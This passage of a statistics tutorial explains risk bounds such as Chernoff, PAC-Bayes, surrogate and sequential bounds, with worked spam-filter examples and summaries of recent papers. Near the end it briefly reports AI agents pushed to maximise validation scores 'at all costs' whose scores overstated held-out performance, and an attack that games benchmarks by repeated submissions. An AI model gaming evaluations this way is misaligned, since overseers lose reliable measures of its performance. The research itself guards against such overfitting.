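The proof first reduces losses in [0,1] to coin flips. As before, we round each loss at random to 0 or 1 without changing its expected value. The function exp(n kl(X̄, p)) is jointly convex in the n losses, because kl is convex and the exponential is convex and increasing. By Jensen's inequality, rounding can only raise the function's expectation. After rounding, the losses are independent flips of a coin with bias p. In the proof of the Chernoff tail bound, the exponential split into a separate factor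 for each loss, so it was enough to bound each factor by a chord. This function doesn't split that way, so we need convexity in all the losses at once.

For coins, the probability of k heads is C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), and exp(n kl(k/n, p)) is the likelihood ratio between a coin with bias k/n and the true coin. When we multiply the two, p cancels:

E[exp(n kl(X̄, p))] = ∑ C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), with k running from 0 to n.

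Each term is the probability that a coin with bias k/n gives exactly k heads. The first and last terms are 1. By Stirling's formula, each of the others is about √(n/(2πk(n − k))). The sum of 1/√(k(n − k)) over these terms is at most π, so Maurer obtains

E[exp(n kl(X̄, p))] ≤ exp(1/(12n)) √(πn/2) + 2.

The right side is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. The proof needs this condition because at n = 7 the right side is 5.36, slightly more than 2√7 ≈ 5.29. The lemma also holds for n from 1 to 7, as one can check by computing the sum directly. At n = 1 the sum equals 2√n exactly.

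Maurer also shows that the expectation is at least √n for coin flips when n ≥ 2, so no constant can replace 2√n. For 1,000 flips, the exact value is about 40.3, compared with 2√n ≈ 63.2.

Before Maurer, the PAC-Bayes theorem had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and n − 1 in place of n. In Maurer's comparison at n = 10,000, a bound that the older theorem guarantees with error probability 1/100 holds with error probability below 1/10,000 under the newer one.

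### The cost when Q equals P

Suppose the company ignores the sample when it chooses Q and keeps Q = P. Then KL(Q‖P) is zero, and the whole sample is held-out data. For each message, the average loss over filters from P is a number in [0,1], and these numbers are independent. The Chernoff risk bound from the 2022 note by Foong and colleagues therefore applies, with ln(1/δ) in the numerator where the PAC-Bayes bound still has ln(2√n/δ).

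If the average empirical risk is 0.02 on 1,000 messages, the held-out limit at δ = 0.05 is 0.0328 and the PAC-Bayes limit is 0.0415. With the same empirical risk, the PAC-Bayes limit would fall to 0.0328 with about 2,540 messages. The PAC-Bayes limit equals the limit from the Chernoff risk bound with δ 63 times smaller.

When Q puts all its probability on one filter h, KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and the PAC-Bayes bound is the Occam bound with the same extra ln(2√n) in the numerator. For one filter out of 1,000, this term explains the difference between the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.0530 and the union bound of 0.0464.

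The extra √n term comes from applying Markov's inequality to exp(n kl(X̄, p)), whose expectation grows like √n. The Chernoff risk bound uses the lower-tail bound at a single threshold and does not involve this expectation. Maurer calls Markov's inequality the loosest step and expects that any proof without the √n term "would have to follow a completely different path."

Langford asked in 2002 whether the ln(2√n) term in the kl bound could be removed. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) showed that replacing kl with another convex function in the proof cannot give a tighter bound, on average over samples, than the kl bound without this term. They left open whether the bound without the term is valid.

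Catoni's bound avoids the term in exchange for an earlier commitment. For any β > 0 chosen before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

p_Q ≤ [1 − exp(−βX̄_Q − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−β)).

The proof is the same, except that −βq − ln(1 − p + p exp(−β)) replaces kl(q, p). For coins, the expected exponential is then exactly 1 instead of about √n. In the example with the 50 best filters, β = 0.7 gives a limit of 0.0393 instead of 0.0467, and every β between 0.3 and 1.5 gives a smaller limit than the kl bound. But the company can't try several values of β on the sample and report the smallest limit without adjusting it to account for the choice.

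### Training on all the data or holding some out

A held-out bound has a lower numerator but leaves fewer points for training. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) explains that a larger training set gives a better predictor but leaves a smaller test set, which gives a looser guarantee. PAC-Bayes uses every point both to train and to bound the risk, but the KL(Q‖P) term in the numerator loosens its bound.

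PAC-Bayes should have the greatest advantage on very small samples, where every training point matters. In 2021, Foong and colleagues tested how tight each kind of bound could be in principle, using artificial classification problems with a single feature and as few as 30 data points. For each bound, they trained a neural network on 80,000 such problems to act as a learning algorithm that makes the bound small, then measured the average limit on 1,024 new problems at δ = 0.1.

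The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any held-out Chernoff bound. They came from using 40% of the points to choose P and computing the bound on the other 60%, while Q could depend on all of them. The lowest bounds overall were Clopper–Pearson bounds, with 40% of the points for training and 60% for testing. However, the predictors trained this way had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictors at the same split, because they learned from fewer points.

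Part of the advantage of Clopper–Pearson comes from a limit of the PAC-Bayes proof method. When Q = P, the best bound this type of proof can give is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than Clopper–Pearson for binary losses. Foong and colleagues leave it as an open problem to find a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to Clopper–Pearson when Q = P.

Choosing P with part of the data is also common for neural networks, since otherwise KL(Q‖P) tends to be large. But the more data are used to choose P, the more the method resembles an ordinary train–test split. García-Pérez and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method becomes equivalent to such a split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. They also describe the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

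A variant in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* needs no separate test set. It divides the training data into two parts, learns a set of classifiers on each part, and evaluates each set on the other part. The theorem bounds the risk of a weighted combination of the two sets.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give more recent results for language models in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Their predictors are safety judges, language models that classify other models' responses as safe or unsafe. Lamb et al. adapt public judges such as Llama Guard 3 to new data by training a small number of extra weights. They then round and compress these weights, and use the length of the compressed description to set P.

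The smallest adaptation of the 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits to describe, or 91 bits in a prefix-free code, which corresponds to a KL of about 63 nats. Standard adaptations of the same kind take 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and their bounds were useless in every case.

For a judge with 1 billion parameters, the PAC-Bayes bound at δ = 0.05 was 0.394 on a dataset of 792 examples, where the test error rate was 0.204. On 300,567 examples, the bound was 0.226 and the test error rate was 0.213.

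Lamb and colleagues compared these PAC-Bayes bounds with Chernoff bounds computed on a held-out 0.1% to 50% of the training data. The PAC-Bayes bounds were tighter when very little data was held out, by up to 0.27 on the smallest dataset. The held-out bounds were already tighter with about 10% held out on the two smallest datasets, and with about 1% held out on a dataset of 28,984 examples. On the largest dataset, the two kinds of bound stayed within 0.03 of each other.

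The held-out 10% is only about 79 of the 792 examples, though Lamb and colleagues describe it as a substantial share of a small dataset. With 16 mistakes on those 79 examples, the Chernoff limit is 0.326. Even on this small dataset, then, ordinary splits gave guarantees at least as good as PAC-Bayes, and Clopper–Pearson would have lowered the held-out limits for binary losses further. A better argument for their method is that its limits depend on how simple the adaptation is, which doesn't enter into a held-out bound. That dependence may help explain why some models generalise well, but certifying a model doesn't require it.

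Their limits could also be slightly lower. Each Q puts all its probability on one judge, so the Occam bound applies, and it doesn't include the term ln(2 + √(2n)), which they use in place of ln(2√n). For 792 examples this term is 3.7, which is small compared with the 63 for the description.

### Certifying a predictor through a surrogate

A company may want a guarantee for a network it has already trained, but PAC-Bayes usually certifies a specially trained random predictor, and description-length bounds require a model that compresses well. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) obtain such a guarantee through a surrogate, a second predictor that is easier to certify. They first bound the surrogate's risk, then bound how much the original network, the target, can differ from the surrogate.

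With a binary loss, the target can be wrong where the surrogate is right only if their answers differ. Therefore

risk of the target ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that the two disagree.

The company can estimate the second term on unlabelled data, because checking whether two predictors disagree doesn't require the correct answers. Each data point gives a 1 if they disagree and a 0 otherwise, and the Clopper–Pearson bound limits the probability of disagreement. Neither predictor may depend on these data. If each of the two limits fails with probability at most δ/2, the final limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

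Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled messages and 10,000 unlabelled ones. It trains its main filter on all the labelled messages and a surrogate on 500 of them. The surrogate makes 10 mistakes on the other 500, so the Chernoff limit on its risk is 0.0419 at an error probability of 0.025. The two filters disagree on 100 of the unlabelled messages, which gives a Chernoff limit of 0.0129 on the probability of disagreement. Adding the two limits shows that the main filter's risk is at most 0.055 with probability at least 95%, even though no labelled messages were held out to test it.

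For graded losses, Bazinet and colleagues use the Chernoff risk bound. On each data point they take the absolute difference between the two losses and divide it by the length of the loss's range, so that it lies in [0,1]. If D is the average of these scaled differences on m points and r is the length of the range, then with probability at least 1 − δ

risk of the target ≤ risk of the surrogate + r × kl⁻¹(D | ln(1/δ)/m).

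This version needs labelled data because the losses depend on the labels. Unlabelled data are enough if the loss changes by at most K times the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities. Half that sum also lies in [0,1], so we can apply the Chernoff bound to it and multiply the resulting limit by 2K.

Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a small image network for MNIST's handwritten digits and on ResNet18, a larger network, for CIFAR-10. They set aside 10% of the training data for validation and 20% of the rest for measuring disagreement. The target networks had test error rates of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the limits, averaged over five runs, at an overall probability of 99%. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label, and they capped it at about 9.21.

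| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | MNIST, error rate | CIFAR-10, error rate | MNIST, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Short description of its weights | 3.5% | 35.1% | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% | 0.26 | 1.42 |
| Sample compression with Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% | 1.27 | 7.49 |
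| Best subset chosen by other methods | 21.5% | 81.7% | 0.90 | 5.71 |

Two earlier bounds that apply directly to the unmodified networks were far higher. One, based on dividing the inputs into regions, gave 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. The other, based on the size of the weights, was millions of times larger than 100%.

The best surrogate in every column gets its guarantee from held-out data. The PAC-Bayes surrogates on CIFAR-10 come close to doing the same. They started from a network trained on 60% or 70% of the data, and their average KL between Q and P was only 1.6. With 10,000 to 20,000 points left for the bound, ln(2√n) is between 5.3 and 5.6, so this term added more to the bound than the KL did.

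The method works poorly when the target is much better than its surrogate. If the target is right on a data point and the surrogate is wrong, that point counts twice in the limit, once as a mistake by the surrogate and once as a disagreement. The probability of disagreement is at least the difference between the two risks, so the limit is at least twice the surrogate's risk, minus the target's risk. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates with short descriptions had a test error rate of 15.0%, so the limit for a target at 5.84% would be at least about 24%, even with unlimited data.

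If the disagreement data have labels, testing the target on them directly is usually better. On the 9,000 such images from CIFAR-10, an error rate of 5.84% would give a Chernoff limit of 6.6% at δ = 0.01, compared with 17.4% from the best surrogate. The cross-entropy version always requires labels, but it can still help when the labelled held-out sample is small, the surrogate has a tight guarantee from other data, and the two models almost always have the same loss.

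Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on classifying Amazon reviews. The surrogates learned to imitate the targets on the same unlabelled reviews used to measure the disagreement. The company would have to account for the choice of surrogate in both parts of the bound, dividing δ among the possible surrogates each time. On a graded loss with a maximum of 0.18, the bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. The bound for GPT-2 is valid but not far below the maximum.

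The disagreement bound is also useful without a certified surrogate. A company that wants to replace a model with a cheaper version can bound how much the risk might rise, even if it has no useful limit on the risk of either model. Bazinet and colleagues did this for the two language models, comparing each with a version that stores each weight in 4 bits. With the better of two compression methods for each model, the compressed version's risk could differ from the original's by at most about 2 percentage points.

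## Assumptions and how they fail in use

The Chernoff risk bound assumes that the losses lie in a known range and are independent, that the test data resemble the data the predictor will be used on, and that the sample size was fixed in advance. It also assumes that nobody used the test data to build the predictor. If one of these assumptions fails, the formula still returns a number, and a reader can't detect the failure from that number alone.

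### Known range

To apply the bound to a loss between a and b, subtract a and divide by b − a. Converting the limit back to the original scale gives

p ≤ a + (b − a) × kl⁻¹((X̄ − a)/(b − a) | ln(1/δ)/n).

A wide range of possible losses makes this limit high. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs 3,000,000. If a test of 1,000 situations produces ten false alarms and no missed fires, the average loss is 20 kroner, but the limit at δ = 0.05 is about 9,100 kroner. If a missed fire cost only 20,000 kroner, the limit would be 115 kroner. No other valid method could do much better with the wider range, because an alarm that misses a fire in 0.3% of situations has a 5% chance of missing none in 1,000, and its missed fires cost an average of almost 9,000 kroner per situation.

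A loss with no known maximum can be clipped, meaning every value above some cap B counts as B. The bound then limits the clipped risk, which may be far below the true risk. Suppose a loss is 0.1 on 999 points out of 1,000 and 1,000 on the remaining one, so the true risk is about 1.1. With a cap of 1, the clipped risk is about 0.10, and a sample of 1,000 points without the rare loss gives an upper limit of 0.125. The limit cannot exceed the cap of 1, so it is below the true risk on every sample.

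Guarantees for unbounded data require a known bound on a moment or the tail of the distribution (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025, *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*). Suppose, for instance, that X is a non-negative loss and we know that the mean of X² is at most M. Clipping X at a cap B lowers it by at most X²/(4B), so adding M/(4B) to the limit on the clipped risk gives a limit on the true risk. The cap must be chosen before the test. In the example, M = 1,001 and B = 300 give a limit of about 2.1 when the sample contains no rare loss.

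Many people instead use approximate intervals, which don't require a known range. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested how well these intervals work on bounded and unbounded measures. They fitted a smooth distribution to each of 456 sets of results, from 19 models on each of 24 tasks, and drew 10,000 artificial samples from each distribution at each sample size.

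The Dice score measures the overlap of two image regions on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 images, nominal 95% intervals for its mean typically had 92.5% coverage with Student's t and 88% to 89% with bootstrap methods, which resample the data. For accuracy, also with 10 images, the Wilson interval had close to 95% coverage, and the Clopper–Pearson interval had more than 95%. One unbounded measure, an average distance between surfaces, needed about 75 images to reach 92.5% coverage, compared with about 25 for the Dice score.

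Hoeffding intervals for the Dice score were typically over three times as wide as Student's t intervals. André and colleagues attribute the extra width to the guarantee holding for every distribution, but much of it comes from Hoeffding's inequality itself. The Gaffke bound, which they did not test, gives the same guarantee and produces narrower intervals when variance is low, as it is for such scores. Their coverage figures are medians over realistic distributions, whereas Abraham's figure of 31.4% for Student's t was the worst case.

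### Dependent losses

Suppose the 1,000 messages in a test are really 100 messages, each copied ten times. If the filter gets two of the 100 wrong, the company counts 20 mistakes and reports a limit of 0.0328. The correct limit, with n = 100, is 0.0747. If the true risk is 0.05, the reported limit is too low on 26% of such samples instead of at most 5%.

Real data often come in clusters, such as messages from one sender or scans of one patient. André and colleagues warn that ignoring these clusters generally makes intervals too narrow. If each cluster has m losses and any two losses in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of X̄ is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent losses. With ten messages per sender and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so the average of 1,000 messages is about as precise as the average of 526 independent ones. This correction is only rough because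 ρ is usually unknown.

A safe remedy is to average the losses within each cluster and treat each average as one data point. The averages are in [0,1], and they are independent if the clusters are. If each sender is a cluster, 100 senders give n = 100. Averaging may waste information if messages from the same sender are only weakly related, but the Gaffke bound recovers some of it, because the averages then vary less than 0-or-1 losses with the same mean. If the clusters differ in size, the limit applies to a random message from a random sender.

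The tail bound still holds for dependent losses if each loss has expected value p given all the earlier losses, because we can then bound the expected exponential one factor at a time. The betting bound for a fixed n needs a stronger condition, as an example by Ming and colleagues shows. Translated into losses with mean 0.875, their example has a first loss of 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0.75 the second loss is always 0.875, and after a 1 it is 0 with probability 1/8 and otherwise 1. At δ = 0.5, the betting bound rejects the true mean with probability 9/16.

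### Sampling without replacement

If a company draws messages from a fixed archive and never draws the same one twice, the losses are dependent, but the bound still holds. If the filter gets R of the archive's N messages wrong, then p = R/N. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, following Václav Chvátal, proves the bound by showing that the expected exponential of the total loss is no larger than it would be for independent losses with the same p.

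Let H be the number of mistakes in a sample of n. Any j given positions in the sample all contain mistakes with probability

(R/N) × ((R − 1)/(N − 1)) × … × ((R − j + 1)/(N − j + 1)) ≤ pʲ.

The expected number of sets of j mistakes in the sample, E[C(H, j)], is therefore at most C(n, j)pʲ. For λ > 0, put τ = exp(λ), so that τ − 1 is positive. Expanding τ^H = (1 + (τ − 1))^H with the binomial theorem gives

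E[τ^H] = ∑ (τ − 1)ʲ E[C(H, j)] ≤ ∑ C(n, j)((τ − 1)p)ʲ = (1 − p + pτ)ⁿ.

The rest of the proof is the same as for coin flips. Counting correct labels instead of mistakes gives the bound on the lower tail. This argument covers only binary losses, but Hoeffding's 1963 paper extends the result to losses that take any value in [0,1].

If a random half of an archive of 2,000 messages contains 20 mistakes, the Chernoff limit of 0.0328 on the mistake rate allows at most 65 mistakes in the whole archive. The exact calculation lowers this to 52 because it accounts for half the archive having already been checked. Neither limit applies to future messages.

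A similar result holds for binary losses that are negatively correlated, meaning that for every set of points, the probability of a mistake on all of them is at most the product of the separate probabilities. An extreme case is a test made up of pairs of messages where the filter always errs on exactly one message in each pair, chosen at random, so the average loss is always 0.5. Copied messages violate the condition, because if the filter errs on a message with probability p, it errs on both copies with probability p rather than at most p².

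The proof, due to Russell Impagliazzo and Valentine Kabanets, selects each data point independently with probability λ and asks how likely it is that all the selected points are mistakes. By negative correlation and the arithmetic–geometric mean inequality, this probability is at most (1 − λ + λp)ⁿ. If X̄ is at least q, at most (1 − q)n points are correct, and the selection misses them all with probability at least (1 − λ)^((1−q)n). Therefore

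P(X̄ ≥ q) ≤ [(1 − λ + λp)/(1 − λ)^(1−q)]ⁿ,

and λ = (q − p)/(q(1 − p)) turns the right-hand side into exp(−n kl(q, p)). For an upper limit on the risk, the correct predictions must satisfy the same condition.

### A change in the data after the test

The bound limits the risk on the population that the company sampled. The earlier filter errs only on private messages, with probability 0.20. If 10% of the test messages are private, its risk is 0.02, and 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages give a limit of 0.0328. If half the messages are private after launch, its risk is 0.10. More test data from the old mix of messages would only bring the limit closer to 0.02.

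A limit on the size of the change restores a guarantee. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a loss in [0,1], the expected loss under the new distribution exceeds the old one by at most this distance, because in the worst case the loss is 1 wherever the new distribution has added probability and 0 wherever it has removed some. So if the distance is at most v, the new risk is at most

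kl⁻¹(X̄ | ln(1/δ)/n) + v.

With v = 0.05, the limit is 0.0828. In the example the distance is 0.40, so the limit is 0.433, which is valid but far above the true risk of 0.10.

If only the mix of message types changes, it is better to bound the risk for each type separately and average the limits, weighted by the new proportions. With no mistakes on 900 work messages and 20 mistakes on 100 private ones, the limits at δ = 0.025 each are 0.0041 and 0.322. If the new mix is half work and half private messages, the combined limit is 0.163.

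Shifts in the data distribution can matter much more than sampling error. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises earlier work that repeated the original collection process to build new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and most of the drop seems to come from differences between the old and new images. By comparison, a model with an error rate of 5% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 has a Chernoff limit of 5.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points higher.

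### Stopping when the limit looks good

The bound allows a 5% chance of failure at each sample size separately. If a company recomputes the limit after every message and stops when it likes the result, the limit has many chances to fail. For a filter that guesses at random, and so has a risk of 0.5, the probability that the limit has fallen below 0.5 at some point is 3.1% after 5 messages, just over the allowed 5% after 19, 6.0% after 29 and roughly 12% after 1,000.

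If the test never ends, the limit is certain to fail eventually. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n independent coin flips keeps returning to about √(2p(1 − p) ln ln n/n) below p. The margin in the Chernoff bound is about √(2p(1 − p) ln(1/δ)/n), which is smaller than that gap once ln n exceeds 1/δ. At δ = 0.05 this takes about 485 million messages, so in practice the failures come from earlier looks.

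### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence is a sequence of limits that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, the limit is valid whenever the company stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data.

Most confidence sequences rest on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose a non-negative quantity M_t starts at 1, and its expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its current value. Then

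P(M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

M_t is like the capital of a gambler who can only play fair or unfavourable games and who quits on reaching 1/δ. The gambler's expected capital never exceeds 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

For the Chernoff bound, let S_t be the total loss after t points and take

M_t = exp(λS_t)/(1 − p + p exp(λ))ᵗ.

The chord inequality implies that each new data point multiplies M_t by a factor with expectation at most 1. Fixing λ at −0.51 then gives the linear formula from the section on simpler bounds, p ≤ 1.277X̄ + 2.50 ln(1/δ)/t, which now holds at all t simultaneously. But the company must fix λ before the test, and the upper limit on p approaches 1.277X̄ instead of X̄ as t grows.

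Averaging over many values of λ avoids this problem, because an average of such quantities still satisfies Ville's condition. For coins, we can average the likelihood ratio over all alternative biases with equal weight. If there are k mistakes after t messages, the limit is the largest p for which

(t + 1) × P(exactly k mistakes in t flips of a coin with bias p) ≥ δ.

A cruder method applies the union bound over all sample sizes. *BARS* (2026) gives time t an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²), and these add up to δ because the sum of 1/t² is π²/6. The table compares the methods at an empirical risk of 0.02 and δ = 0.05.

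| Upper limit on the risk | t = 1,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff, one sample size fixed in advance | 0.0328 | 0.0211 |
| All sample sizes, λ fixed at −0.51 | 0.0330 | 0.0256 |
| All sample sizes, average over biases | 0.0421 | 0.0220 |
| All sample sizes, union bound | 0.0578 | 0.0234 |

The single λ works very well at 1,000 messages because it suits that sample size and empirical risk. The averaging method is better for a company that doesn't know when it will stop sampling. The betting bound with the higher threshold gives a similar limit, 0.0415 at 1,000 messages.

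For large t, averaging gives an excess over X̄ that shrinks like √(ln t/t). Stitching, which uses a different λ for each of a series of successively longer time intervals, reaches √(ln ln t/t), the best possible rate. Chugg and Ramdas note that its benefit often appears only at very large sample sizes. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2021) combines stitching with Bentkus's bound to improve on sequences based on Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities. If the company knows it will stop between two given sample sizes, *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) shows how to stay close to the ordinary Chernoff bound throughout that range.

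### Consulting the test set repeatedly

The union bound over a fixed list doesn't cover a predictor that someone designs after seeing earlier test scores, even if that person never sees the test data.

A union bound can fail for a classifier that was not on a list fixed before the test. Suppose a company submits 401 filters that label messages at random and learns how many mistakes each makes on the same 1,000 messages. It reverses the labels of every filter that made more than 500 mistakes, then submits the majority vote of the adjusted filters. The adjusted filters are right on about 51.3% of the test messages on average, and the vote combines these small advantages into an accuracy of about 69%. On new messages the vote is right only half the time. A union bound over all 402 submissions gives an upper limit of about 0.371 on the vote's risk, well below the true risk of 0.5.

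Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, used a similar attack on four language model benchmarks. They submitted routers that sent each prompt to one of two models at random, and their final submission was a majority vote. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the per-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks.

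Allouah and Duchi also show how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to track the best score among k submissions. The size grows like ln k if the number of criteria is fixed, as it would for a fixed list, and like √k if the number of criteria is of order ln k. These results show what a determined attacker can do, but not how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

Evidence from ordinary model development is reassuring about the reuse of test sets. Models that did better on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets generally also did better on the new versions, and a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to the public leaderboards.

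Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning directly. Choosing among 30 random settings by their test scores, rather than their scores on separate validation data, raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on small text datasets. Tuning every model this way barely changed the rankings. But the search drew all 30 settings without looking at any scores, so the experiment tested only selection from a fixed list. The union bound covers this kind of selection with a small increase in the limit, from 0.0328 to 0.0401 for 30 candidates and 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages.

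Restricting what the developer learns can restore the guarantee for adaptive choices. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, one group of AI agents learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. Once the training data and random seeds are fixed, the sequence of yes-or-no answers determines the next model. Every model an agent could submit is therefore on a list fixed before the test, with one entry for each possible sequence. If the last of 50 submissions is the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences. With δ split equally among the seven improvements, the limit on the risk for 20 mistakes on 1,000 messages is 0.0635.

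The agents did as well with these one-bit answers as with full scores. On five classification tasks, the Chernoff form of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Other agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of their 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

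*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier and was told only which change, if any, was accepted. The acceptance test divides the error probability among all possible histories of decisions. It accepted no false improvements and reached almost the same final accuracy as other methods, for which up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. The number of possible histories grows, so later changes need stronger evidence, and eventually small improvements can be detected only with a fresh test set.
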